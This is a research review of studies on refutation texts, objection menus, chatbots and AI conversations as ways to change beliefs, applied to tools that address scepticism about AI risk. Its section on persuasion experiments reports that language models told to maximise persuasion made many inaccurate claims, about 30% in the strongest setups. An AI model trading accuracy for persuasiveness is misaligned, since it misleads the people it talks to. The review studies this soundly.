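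Attitudes are even harder to change. A reader might learn that genetically modified food is safe and still dislike the idea of eating it. Seven of the studies in Danielson and colleagues' analysis measured attitudes, and the average effect was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The most pessimistic figure comes from a 2023 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation don't work on average (d = 0.11). Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explains that this average counts the belief a correction removes as positive and the belief it fails to remove as negative. Suppose people rate a false claim's credibility at 10 out of 100 if they have never heard it, 50 if they have heard only the claim, and 30 if they have heard both the claim and a correction. The correction has removed 20 of the 40 points the claim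 had added and left the other 20 in place, so the average would be zero.

When Simmons separated the two effects, corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48, while the belief that persisted came to 0.39. Simmons warns against relying even on these numbers because the studies differ so much. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends combining the effects and points out that the meta-analysis was mainly meant to examine what makes corrections work better or worse. That may justify the rest of the analysis, but the combined average is still a poor measure of whether corrections work. Corrections usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

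An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking*, suggests a risk for tools that ask readers to explain their objections. Across 6,878 participants, corrections were less effective when people had come up with reasons to support the false claim. Someone who types three reasons why AI is harmless before seeing a reply might similarly become harder to persuade. But the tool can then answer those exact reasons, which may more than offset this effect.

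Whether a belief stands alone also matters. Asterhan and Resnick (2019) point out in *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change* that some of the strong results concern isolated beliefs, such as the idea that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Positive results are less common for subjects like natural selection, where several mistaken ideas support each other. Scepticism about AI risk may be more like the natural selection case, since the experts in Field's survey who held one objection often held others too.

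Asterhan and Resnick tested whether discussion would help with such a subject. They divided 100 students into three groups:

- Fifty read a refutation text about evolution, then worked in pairs to discuss and correct wrong answers to problems.
- Twenty-six read the same text, then solved problems alone.
- Twenty-four read an expository text, then solved problems alone.

The refutation text had a strong effect even on this difficult subject, but discussion added nothing. This result is only weak evidence against dialogue, because Asterhan and Resnick chose their sample size to detect large effects and could have missed a modest benefit. The students were also talking to each other rather than to someone who knew the subject well. The pairs that improved were more likely to have discussed the core principles of evolution.

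### Mentioning an objection without answering it

Persuasion researchers have asked a similar question about one-sided and two-sided messages. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for a position. A two-sided message also mentions arguments against it, and either refutes them or leaves them unanswered.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to the blog post *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the counterargument were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and people found them more credible. Two-sided messages that left the counterargument unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided ones. Mike Allen's earlier meta-analysis found the same pattern in persuasiveness.

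Differences in persuasiveness between two versions of a message are usually small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or how strongly to frighten people. The better option typically had an advantage equal to a correlation of about 0.10, or an effect size of roughly 0.2. That is about half the advantage of refutation texts on tests of knowledge. The option that was better on average could also do worse in a particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that a small difference between two messages doesn't mean either is ineffective, since both may persuade people well.

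These findings suggest a problem with menus of objections. A reader who clicks on one of eight objections also sees seven others without answers, some of which may be new to them. The harm may be negligible, because a line in a menu is much weaker than a developed counterargument and these studies didn't test menus. Makers could still easily reduce the risk by putting a one-sentence reply under each objection.

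The findings also give persuaders a reason to leave out objections they can't answer. A tool meant to inform people should include those objections anyway, even if that makes the case less persuasive.

### Errors, forecasts and values

Refutation text studies use topics where the researchers know the right answer. Schroeder and Kucera included only studies that measured factual learning "rather than beliefs or opinions". They say an important question for future work is how readers' existing beliefs affect the results when a topic has no clear scientific answer. Many objections to AI risk are predictions or judgements about what matters, and some combine these with a factual error.

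| Objection | Kind | Does refutation text research cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine would need a wish to survive before it resisted shutdown | Error | Yes |
| Talk of extinction has reduced attention to present harms | Factual claim, with some uncertainty | Partly |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | Forecast | No |
| AI will do what we ask | Forecast | No |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Forecast | No |
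| We can always switch AI off | Forecast, sometimes based on an error | Only the error |
| Present harms should come first | Value judgement | No |
| A future without humans would be no worse | Value judgement | No |

The belief about a wish to survive suits a refutation text because readers can accept the correction without accepting the case for AI risk. Even Thorstad accepts the basic point about goals. People who worry about AI make factual errors too, such as thinking that current chatbots would go along with the tumour plan in Russell's thought experiment.

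Forecasts don't fit the format, because a writer can't honestly say that the reader's forecast is wrong. Many of the experts in Field's survey thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. Some may have changed their minds since, but a text that treated their view as a simple misconception would misrepresent the debate.

A writer could use softer wording. *The Refutation Text (RT) as a bridge for scientific conceptual change* (Amiruddin, Winarno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that calls the belief that recent warming is entirely natural "not quite true". A text about AI timelines would have to be softer still. It could start with the view that human-level AI is far away, explain why some experts expect it sooner, and describe what evidence would support each side.

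Such a text would still help readers hold both views in mind and see where they conflict. But neither view has been proved right, so a reader could reasonably end up somewhere in between. Readers who move towards the writer's forecast may also have been persuaded without becoming more accurate, unlike students who come to accept what a refutation text says about evolution.

Value judgements are even further from what these studies cover, and the lack of a reliable effect on attitudes is a reason not to expect much. Research on two-sided messages is more relevant to both forecasts and values because it measures persuasion rather than factual learning. It suggests that answering these objections works better than ignoring them, but probably not by much.

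Some objections have parts that need separate replies. An engineer who says that companies already sell kill switches is right about current products, but is also predicting that such switches will keep working on far more capable systems. Swoboda and colleagues' reply about present harms answers only a factual claim, and a reader could accept it and still think that those harms deserve all the attention.

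Correcting an error may also leave the reader's wider view unchanged. Danielson and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility but treats this as an isolated fact, so they understand no more about viruses or fertility than before. Correcting the error about a wish to survive would do little to change a reader's overall estimate of AI risk unless the estimate depended on that error.

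## Does it help to let readers choose which objection is answered?

An essay can answer objections as easily as a menu can, so the case for a menu depends on whether letting readers choose helps. In experiments on genetically modified food and COVID-19 vaccines, prepared answers were no more persuasive when people chose them than when they didn't. Choosing may still save readers time, which would matter more for AI risk because there is much more to read.

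### From discussion groups to menus

The cognitive scientist Sacha Altay first studied small groups discussing the evidence on genetically modified food and vaccines. The discussions moved people towards the scientific consensus, according to a thesis summary from ENS, a university in Paris. The Communication Initiative's *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*, a summary of one of Altay's later studies, gives a likely reason. People who read a message meant to change their minds usually think of counterarguments, which a leaflet can't answer.

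Nobody can organise discussion groups for a whole country, so Altay's team collected the most common counterarguments and wrote a reply to each. Few people need all the replies, so a chatbot let people choose the relevant ones. The makers of AI risk tools reason in much the same way. The chatbots from Altay's team were menus of prepared material, which makes them more like Trötzmüller and Gates's guide than like whycare.

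### Genetically modified food: a menu against a full list

Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, compared four ways of presenting genetically modified organisms (GMOs):

- a short description of GMOs, as a control
- a statement that scientists agree GMOs are safe
- a list of common arguments against GMOs with a rebuttal to each, all visible at once
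- a chatbot in which people selected the arguments they wanted to see rebutted

The statement about scientific agreement improved attitudes compared with the control. The rebuttals improved them much more, with no detectable difference between people who saw the whole list and people who selected from it. The obvious explanation is that the extra improvement came from the rebuttals themselves rather than from being able to choose among them. Without the group that saw the whole list, the experiment would have looked like a clear success for interactive chatbots.

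Brand and Stafford (2022) report in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* that, for three of the four arguments, the best predictor of whether people selected an argument was how negative their initial view on that point was. People were therefore using the menu as intended, to find replies to their own concerns, but the chatbot still had no advantage over the list.

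On average, chatbot users spent less time than people who read the list but got a similar benefit, which is the best evidence that choice saves time. The experiment also linked time spent to attitude change, so a menu that cuts reading time could persuade less. That apparently didn't happen here, perhaps because the extra rebuttals in the list mostly answered concerns the reader didn't have.

Altay and colleagues also found that people with the most negative attitudes changed the most. This is encouraging for anyone writing for sceptics, but these people also had the most room to change, and some extreme answers become more moderate anyway when people are asked again.

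### COVID-19 vaccines: a menu against 93 words

Altay's team also built a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines and tested it on 701 French participants in late December 2020. *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (Altay, Hacquin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a few minutes with the chatbot improved attitudes to the vaccines (standardised effect 0.23) and willingness to have one (0.12).

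The chatbot opened with six questions, such as whether the vaccines were safe. Each answer led to further questions, for a total of 51 questions and answers, with links to sources. At any stage, users could ask "Why should I trust you?" and read who the researchers were and who had funded them. The control group read 93 words about how vaccines work.

According to *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a press release from the French national research centre (CNRS), the number of people with positive views rose by 37% among chatbot users and hardly changed in the control group. Of the 338 people who used the chatbot, 145 (43%) had positive views beforehand and 199 (59%) did afterwards, a rise of 16 percentage points. The number who said they would refuse the vaccine fell from 123 (36%) to 99 (29%).

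This result can't show that choice helped. Chatbot users chose what to read, but they also received far more information. Most people can read the 93-word control text in about half a minute, while half of the chatbot users spent between 5 and 12 minutes. Chatbot users also saw answers to common objections and could find out who was behind the project, whereas the control text named no source. Any of these differences could have produced the effect. The researchers designed the study to test whether the chatbot worked, not to compare an interactive format with a long text.

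The researchers surveyed the participants again one to two weeks later and found no significant difference between the groups in attitudes or intentions. They offer two explanations, according to The Communication Initiative. The chatbot's effect may have lasted while the control group caught up, because French media were covering the vaccination campaign intensively. Or chatbot users may have gone back to their old views, and the coverage then made both groups more favourable to vaccination. The researchers lean towards the first explanation but call the evidence inconclusive.

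Two later trials of vaccine chatbots gave mixed results. ScienceUpFirst's *Interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy among adolescents* describes one with nearly 9,000 pupils in 399 French schools, where both class activities and a chatbot improved attitudes. The other recruited more than 2,000 people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore who were responsible for unvaccinated children or elderly relatives. LSHTM, a public health university in London, reports that using a chatbot for a week did not improve their confidence in vaccines overall. This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, since *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* notes that the samples fell short of their targets when vaccine uptake surged after Omicron emerged. Neither trial tested whether answers work better when people choose them.

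### Chosen answers against random ones

Brand and Stafford made that comparison in May 2021. They translated and updated the French chatbot's material and had an epidemiologist check it. They recruited 716 British adults who had told a survey platform they were against the COVID-19 vaccines (479 people) or neutral (237).

The material covered five main questions: whether the vaccines were safe, whether they worked, whether scientists had rushed them, whether the makers were trustworthy and whether vaccination was necessary. Each had four sub-questions, which made 20 dialogues of 200 to 500 words each. Each dialogue had a brief answer followed by two or three further questions and replies. Every participant read four dialogues, each on a different main question. Half of the participants chose their dialogues, and a computer picked at random for the rest.

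This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of choice, because the two groups read the same kind of material in the same amounts. Brand and Stafford also showed everyone the same statement about who they were and why people could trust them. They publicly recorded in advance their prediction that the people who chose would change their views more and find the experience more engaging.

| | Would refuse a vaccine | Undecided | Would accept |
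|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their dialogues: before | 194 | 93 | 70 |
| Chose their dialogues: after | 167 | 107 | 83 |
| Random dialogues: before | 189 | 95 | 75 |
| Random dialogues: after | 150 | 124 | 85 |

Across both groups, refusal fell from 53% to 44%. The number who refused fell by 27 among people who chose and by 39 among those assigned at random, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Attitudes improved by similar amounts in both groups. People who chose rated the experience as slightly more engaging, but that difference could also be due to chance.

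The study may have been too small to detect a real effect of choice, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one. Brand and Stafford's model gives an 89% probability that the effect on willingness lies within a range whose upper end is about a 15% increase in the odds. About 16% of the people who weren't already willing became more willing during the study, so even at the upper end, choice would have changed the minds of only about two more people in every hundred.

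Most of the shifts were small. Of the 93 people who became more willing, 62 went from refusing to undecided, and only six went straight from refusing to accepting.

The fall in refusal is also less certain than the comparison between the groups. Everyone read about vaccines, so there is no group that read an unrelated text to show how much answers would have changed anyway. Brand and Stafford argue that drift towards the middle is unlikely, because it should have been strongest among people who were against the vaccines, and they were less likely to change than neutral people. That is reasonable, but participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Both problems would apply equally to people who read chosen dialogues and people who read random ones, so neither affects the comparison between them.

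### Why choosing added so little

The simplest explanation is that random answers were already relevant. The French team had based the questions on a survey of people's reasons for accepting or refusing the vaccine, so every dialogue answered a common concern. Someone worried about safety had a four in five chance of getting a safety dialogue at random, but only a one in five chance of getting any particular one. The people who chose also couldn't use all four picks on safety, as visitors to a website could.

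People's views about a vaccine may also be connected. Someone may rate it as unsafe, rushed and unnecessary largely because they distrust it in general, and a good answer to any of these concerns could reduce that distrust. Field found that objections to AI risk also tend to go together.

Readers may also be poor judges of which answer would change their mind. The GMO experiment showed that people select the points they feel most negative about, but these may be the points on which they are hardest to persuade. For example, a reader might think there is a 5% chance that AI systems will seek power and a 20% chance that people would fail to stop them if they did. The reader picks the objection about power-seeking because the idea seems absurd, and the reply raises the 5% to 6%. A reply about whether people could stop the systems might have raised the 20% to 60%. The reply they chose raises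 their overall estimate from 1% to 1.2%, while the other would have raised it to 3%.

Brand and Stafford put more weight on reading time. Their participants spent a median of four minutes on the dialogues. Attitudes improved more among those who spent longer, though they were no more likely to become willing to have the vaccine. Four dialogues came to between 800 and 2,000 words, so many people must have skimmed. They conclude that the material has to hold people's attention. But they didn't assign anyone to read for longer, and people who were already open to the vaccine may have read more carefully. French chatbot users generally spent longer than the British readers, yet refusal fell less in France (seven points) than in Britain (nine).

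Trust may also have helped. Everyone in the British study first read that the researchers had public funding and no links to pharmaceutical companies, and many participants thanked them for not calling anyone an "anti-vaxxer". The study can't show whether this made a difference, because both groups had the same experience. If it did, changing minds will be harder for AI risk tools. The fund behind whycare campaigns on AI risk, so it can't present itself as neutral in the way that two university researchers could.

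These studies don't rule out a benefit from answers written for a particular person, because participants chose among fixed answers. A live AI dialogue can respond to the reasons someone gives.

### Clickable text against linear text

Letting readers choose also has drawbacks. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* lists several from earlier research on hypertext, which is text that readers navigate by clicking links. Readers can lose track of where they are, misjudge how much text there is, or feel overwhelmed by the number of options. A visitor who has opened four answers on AISafety.info may not know whether they have seen half of the argument or a small fraction of it, while someone reading an essay can see its length and order. The table of contents in Trötzmüller and Gates's guide partly solves this problem.

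Despite these drawbacks, people don't seem to learn less from hypertext. In 1996 Chen and Rada combined 13 studies that compared it with other formats, and hypertext did better in eight. The average correlation was 0.12, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.24, but results varied a lot between studies. The software is very old, so this is at best weak evidence about a modern website.

More recent studies of educational software have tested learner control, which means letting students decide such things as the pace and order of a lesson. *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) combined 29 effects from 18 studies and found an average benefit of 0.05, which is close to zero. A 1996 review had reached much the same conclusion. Kurtz (2014), in *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction*,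 reports that advances in technology had not made the difference Karich's team thought they might.

Some of the exceptions are relevant to AI risk tools. Control had a slightly larger effect on behaviour, such as time spent on the task, than on learning. It also seemed to help more when people studied at home and when the subject was history or social studies. A person reading about AI risk on a website is also at home, and the subject is closer to social studies than to algebra. But with only 29 effects, each of these findings rests on very few studies. Controlling the pace of a lesson also differs from picking an objection.

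Choice seems to make people more willing to put in effort. York University's *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* quotes a meta-analysis in which having a choice increased motivation, effort and performance. The benefit diminished after about five choices, and a reader of Trötzmüller and Gates's five-chapter guide could easily make that many. The choices that motivated people most had no bearing on what they were learning. People may therefore enjoy choosing for its own sake, in which case a menu could keep them interested even without matching answers to their doubts.

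### What a longer argument might change

Both direct tests of choice used material short enough to read in one sitting, which is partly why the full list did well against the chatbot in the GMO experiment. The case for AI risk is much longer. A tool with forty answers of 300 words each would take about 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, while a reader who needed only four of the answers would finish in five minutes.

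Study participants also have a reason to keep reading that ordinary visitors lack. Suppose a long essay raises readers' stated risk probability by six percentage points if they finish it and by one if they give up early. If a fifth of visitors finish, the average gain is two points. Suppose a branching tool raises it by only five points among people who finish, but 60% of them do, and the rest again gain one. The average gain is then 3.4 points, so the tool would have more effect overall, but a study that kept everyone reading to the end would find the essay more effective.

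The numbers are invented, and the tool might just as easily lose more readers than the essay, because a menu gives people a chance to leave at every step. None of these experiments measured how many voluntary readers finish each format. An essay could also be a single page that answers the four or five most common objections. It would take about as little time as the menu, and Brand and Stafford's results suggest that it might persuade just as well.

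The case for AI risk also has a different structure from the case for a vaccine. Brand and Stafford weighted their five attitude questions equally, so an answer that improved someone's rating on any of them raised their overall score. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so a good reply may hardly change the total unless it addresses the step that most lowers the reader's estimate. Random answers might therefore do worse on AI risk than they did on vaccines, and choice might do better, provided that readers can identify that step. The advantage of choice would shrink if readers' separate objections mostly express one general doubt about AI.

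## Does a live conversation persuade more than a written answer?

Unlike a menu, a chatbot can respond to the particular reasons a person gives, and then to whatever they say next. Some experiments have found conversation clearly more persuasive than a written message, and others have found no difference. The advantage seems to be small when the written message is as informative as the conversation and addresses the reader's own reasons.

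### Taking a conversation apart

The most detailed evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who removed features from AI conversations about conspiracy theories one at a time. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then rated their confidence in an AI's one-sentence summary of the theory. They exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4, which had been given their reasons, and rated the summary again.

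The first experiment had 1,290 American participants. In the standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
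| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| Asked for the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a difference that chance couldn't easily explain. Short replies worked at least as well as long ones, even though they cut the AI's output from about 1,230 words per conversation to 590. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, which is more than half the standard effect. Seeming neutral, for example, might still add a point or two.

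When the AI couldn't use evidence or reasoning, it turned to stories, analogies and emotional appeals. It asked one participant, who thought the US government had organised the 9/11 attacks, to imagine the heartache of the victims' families. The participant's belief stayed at 60.

This condition banned reasoning and alternative explanations as well as facts, so it can't show which of them people needed. That matters for AI risk, where much of the case is reasoning about systems nobody has built yet. The result leaves open whether a good argument with few facts would work nearly as well as the standard conversation.

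The content of the conversations is consistent with the experiment's result. Belief fell further when the AI's first message contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources, while building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy made no clear difference. These are only correlations, but participants who changed their minds also mostly credited the AI's facts and logic.

Across three experiments, each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with about two more points of belief change, though people with low trust still changed their beliefs by more than ten points. One participant who wasn't persuaded had no trust in AI and wrote, "This technology will kill us all." A chatbot that warns people about AI may therefore have some trouble persuading the people most ready to agree with its warning.

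### One tailored message

The second experiment tested whether people needed a conversation. It had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who had the full conversation, by 11.8 among people who read a single message from the AI, and by 1.4 among people who chatted with it about something unrelated.

After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, Costello's team estimated that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. Replying to people may therefore account for anywhere from none to about two fifths of the effect. After a conversation, 23% of believers ended up on the disbelieving side of the scale, compared with 17% after a message.

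About 5% of the conversation group left before giving a final rating, compared with under 1% of those who got the message. Counting everyone who left as unchanged raises the message's share of the effect slightly, to 82%.

The AI had tailored the single message to each participant's reasons, so this comparison doesn't show how well a stock answer would have done.

A stock answer may persuade much less than a conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, one on conspiracy theories involving Donald Trump and the other on the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than an irrelevant chat did, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static list of information did. The list therefore reduced belief by only 1.4 and 1.0 points more than the irrelevant chat, or 19% and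 13% of the conversation's effect.

Participants had described the theories in their own words, so a static list is very unlikely to have answered each person's version. The contrast with the 79% for a tailored message suggests that relevance matters a great deal. But the experiments covered different theories, and the lists may have been less informative than Costello's messages.

### Conversation against a 200-word message

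The largest comparison covers political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, talked to an AI that argued for one position, and rated it again. They had to stay for only two turns but averaged seven, which took about nine minutes.

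Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of having a conversation with it. With both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by a little over 10. The conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5.

The "52% more persuasive" figure is relative to the written message's effect, while "kept 79% of the effect" is relative to the conversation's, so the two can't be compared directly. As a share of the conversations' effects, the 200-word messages kept 71% and 66%, both within Costello's interval. The conspiracy conversations were about 27% more persuasive than the single message.

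The political conversations also had advantages besides turn-taking. Nine minutes of chat can hold far more information than 200 words, and people could tell the AI why they disagreed. A longer message that answered those reasons might have closed part of the gap, but the experiments didn't include one. The 41% to 52% range is therefore better read as the advantage of a whole conversation over a short message than as the benefit of replying.

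Giving the AI information about people in advance made it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg's team gave some models the participant's initial opinion and written reasons, and gave others details such as age and party as well. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. But the team measured this gain in conversations, where an AI given no information in advance can still pick up a person's reasons from what they type. A written answer can't be adjusted in this way, so the small gain doesn't mean that tailoring adds little to one.

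### More information, less accuracy

Hackenburg's team also instructed the AI to use different strategies. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to ask about people's views at length before arguing, a method canvassers use, did worse than the basic instruction.

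Across strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need roughly ten more claims than a 200-word message to explain its advantage by claims alone. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims in total, although the newest version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use information. So extra claims probably explain some of conversation's advantage, but perhaps not all of it.

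The same instruction made the AI less accurate. Overall, 81% of its claims were accurate, but for the newest version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to concentrate on information and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. If that holds generally, the makers of an AI risk chatbot could require it to be accurate without making it much less persuasive. They would still have to check its accuracy, because a chatbot tuned only to change p(doom) could become less truthful even if nobody told it to lie.

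The model mattered about as much as the format. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, about as much as conversation added to a written message. Researchers who compare one company's chatbot with another company's essay could therefore easily mistake the quality of the answers for the effect of dialogue.

### Two studies that found no advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no benefit from either tailoring or conversation. They ran one experiment on immigration and one on controversial topics in schools, with about 1,800 Americans in each. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view in one of four ways:

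- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and survey answers
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which asked questions to help people talk themselves into the new position

The treatments generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 points compared with reading or chatting about board games. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation. The interview was often the weakest, and had no clear effect on views about immigration. It was also the only treatment in which the AI was told not to introduce new arguments, which fits the idea that people need information more than a chance to talk.

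The tailoring was limited because the AI knew things like a person's age, religion and party, but not why they held their view. The equivalent for AI risk would be writing one message for engineers and another for teachers without asking either group what they disagree with. These results give little reason to expect much from whycare's questions about age and profession.

The effects were also too small to reveal a modest advantage for conversation. If a message moves people by three points, a conversation that is 41% more persuasive moves them by about 4.2, a difference of 1.2 points. Argyle's team could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. Still, the generic message sometimes did better than the conversations, so their results don't suggest that conversation had an advantage they missed.

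Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared AI, human persuaders and written text more directly, using the same arguments for all three. The participants were Americans who supported or opposed reducing immigration, and the aim was to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. One group read a list of ten arguments, five for each side. A second chatted with GPT-4o, which had the list, and a third chatted with another participant, who could use the list and would earn a dollar for changing their partner's opinion.

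Walter found no significant differences between the three. People who read the list moved most, those who talked to the AI moved somewhat less, and the change among those who talked to a human could have been due to chance. Every group received arguments, and the experiment excluded people who started in the middle, so some of the movement towards the middle was probably ordinary drift, though that would have affected all three groups equally.

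The written text had an unusual advantage here because its readers saw all ten arguments, while a typical AI conversation included only four of them and one new one. Seeing good arguments on both sides is also a natural way to become more moderate, so a text meant to move people from one side to the other might not do as well.

People enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt it addressed their concerns best, but once Walter accounted for learning and trust, neither feeling predicted how much their opinions changed. This is another reason to be careful with ratings like whycare's. People who reported learning something new generally changed their opinions more, although one of Walter's regressions suggests the opposite.

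Among people who talked with the AI, those who heard more arguments changed their views less. Walter suggests that the extra arguments contained little that was new and may have put people off. It's also possible that the AI gave some people more arguments because they weren't changing their views.

### AI against expert persuaders

If information matters so much, an AI should have an advantage over people because it can type faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes.

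The AI moved people's opinions more than any human group did. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points, debaters by 8.3, canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary participants by 4.7. The debaters were still four points behind after coaching that let them study and practise against the same AI.

The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied with 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits eliminated the AI's advantage over the coached debaters and made it 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

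This is useful evidence about turn-taking because the restricted and unrestricted AI took about the same number of turns, roughly six and a half per conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims instead of about 37, and its effect was roughly 30% smaller. The longer delays may also have contributed, since the researchers changed reply speed and length together.

This may be consistent with the result from Costello's team, who halved the length of the AI's replies and found no loss of persuasion. The number of claims per conversation fell by much less, from about 26 to 18. If persuasion rises with the number of claims as Hackenburg and Wagner's results suggest, with each extra claim adding less than the one before, the shorter replies would have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, which Costello's experiment was far too small to detect.

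Participants' suspicion that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Developers of an AI risk chatbot can't rely on users to catch its mistakes, even if it provides links.

The study had no written-text group, so it can't show whether a conversation persuades more than an essay. It also depended on people staying in a conversation for a median of 14 minutes, which the researchers note is hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid.

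Information may also change opinions more than it changes behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to act. Hackenburg and Wagner's team did get people to act with a different kind of information. Their AI explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, and people gave 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than they gave to professional canvassers. A tool that wants readers to write to a politician about AI may need to explain what a letter could accomplish, as well as why AI is dangerous.

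### Comparing the written versions

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what each one compared with conversation.

| Study | Topic | Written version | Did it address the person's own reasons? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | One AI message (first replies in the earlier experiment averaged 445 words) | Yes | Message kept about 79% of the conversation's effect |
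| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British political issues | 200-word AI message | For some people at most | Message kept 66% to 71% |
| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* | Conspiracy theories about recent events | List of information | Presumably not | List kept 13% to 19% |
| Argyle and colleagues | Immigration and schools | One AI message, taking a few minutes at most | No, only background and survey answers | No clear difference |
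| Walter | Immigration | List of ten arguments | No, but it covered both sides | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British political issues | None | Not applicable | AI conversation beat human conversation by 4.6 to 8.2 points in the first experiment |

Relevant information may account for most of the persuasion, with turn-taking adding a little. Costello's results fit this well, because a single message with relevant evidence did nearly as well as a conversation, while a conversation without evidence did badly. Walter's text was as persuasive as the AI when both used the same arguments. Argyle's motivational interviews, which gave people many turns but no new arguments, had the least effect.

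The reading also explains why the static list did so badly against conspiracy theories while Walter's list did well on immigration. People believe in conspiracies for very different reasons, so a general list will miss many of them. Most people's reasons for wanting more or less immigration are familiar, such as jobs and the cost of public services, and ten arguments can cover them. The GMO experiment by Altay's team also fits, since its list rebutted the most common concerns and did as well as its chatbot.

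Some evidence suggests that conversation has a benefit of its own. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared an essay, a chat and a game about sustainable behaviour, each containing the same information. The chat did more than the essay to make people feel the subject was important. However, participants rated their own change in views, and none reported caring less afterwards. They may have wanted to give the researchers a positive answer, especially after a pleasant chat.

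To settle the question, an experiment would have to compare a conversation with a written answer that makes the same number of claims and addresses the same personal reasons, and nobody has run one. Costello's single-message test comes closest, and it suggests that the remaining advantage of conversation is probably around a fifth of the total effect, at least for conspiracy theories.

For AI risk, the share could be larger or smaller. Evidence against a conspiracy theory can be decisive, so one good message may be enough to change someone's mind. A forecast about AI leaves more room for reasonable counterarguments, like the engineer's point about kill switches, and a single message can't answer a counterargument the reader hasn't made yet. But a chatbot can't produce decisive evidence about the future, even over several replies.

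### A prewritten tree or a chatbot?

A branching website falls between a stock message and a tailored one. If one of its prepared objections closely matches a visitor's reason for doubting AI risk, the answer may work almost as well as one written for that visitor. If the match is poor, the visitor gets something more like the static list. How well the prepared objections match people's actual reasons could therefore matter more than whether the tool can hold a conversation.

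Suppose a conversation with a good chatbot would raise a group's stated risk probability by ten points. On Costello's estimate, a written answer that fits the reader's objection would raise it by about eight, and one that doesn't fit might raise it by two. A tree with fitting answers for 60% of its visitors would then produce an average gain of 5.6 points, and one with fitting answers for 90% would produce 7.4. That 1.8-point improvement is nearly as large as the two-point difference between a fitting written answer and a full conversation. These numbers are illustrative, since none of the studies tested a tree or asked about AI risk.

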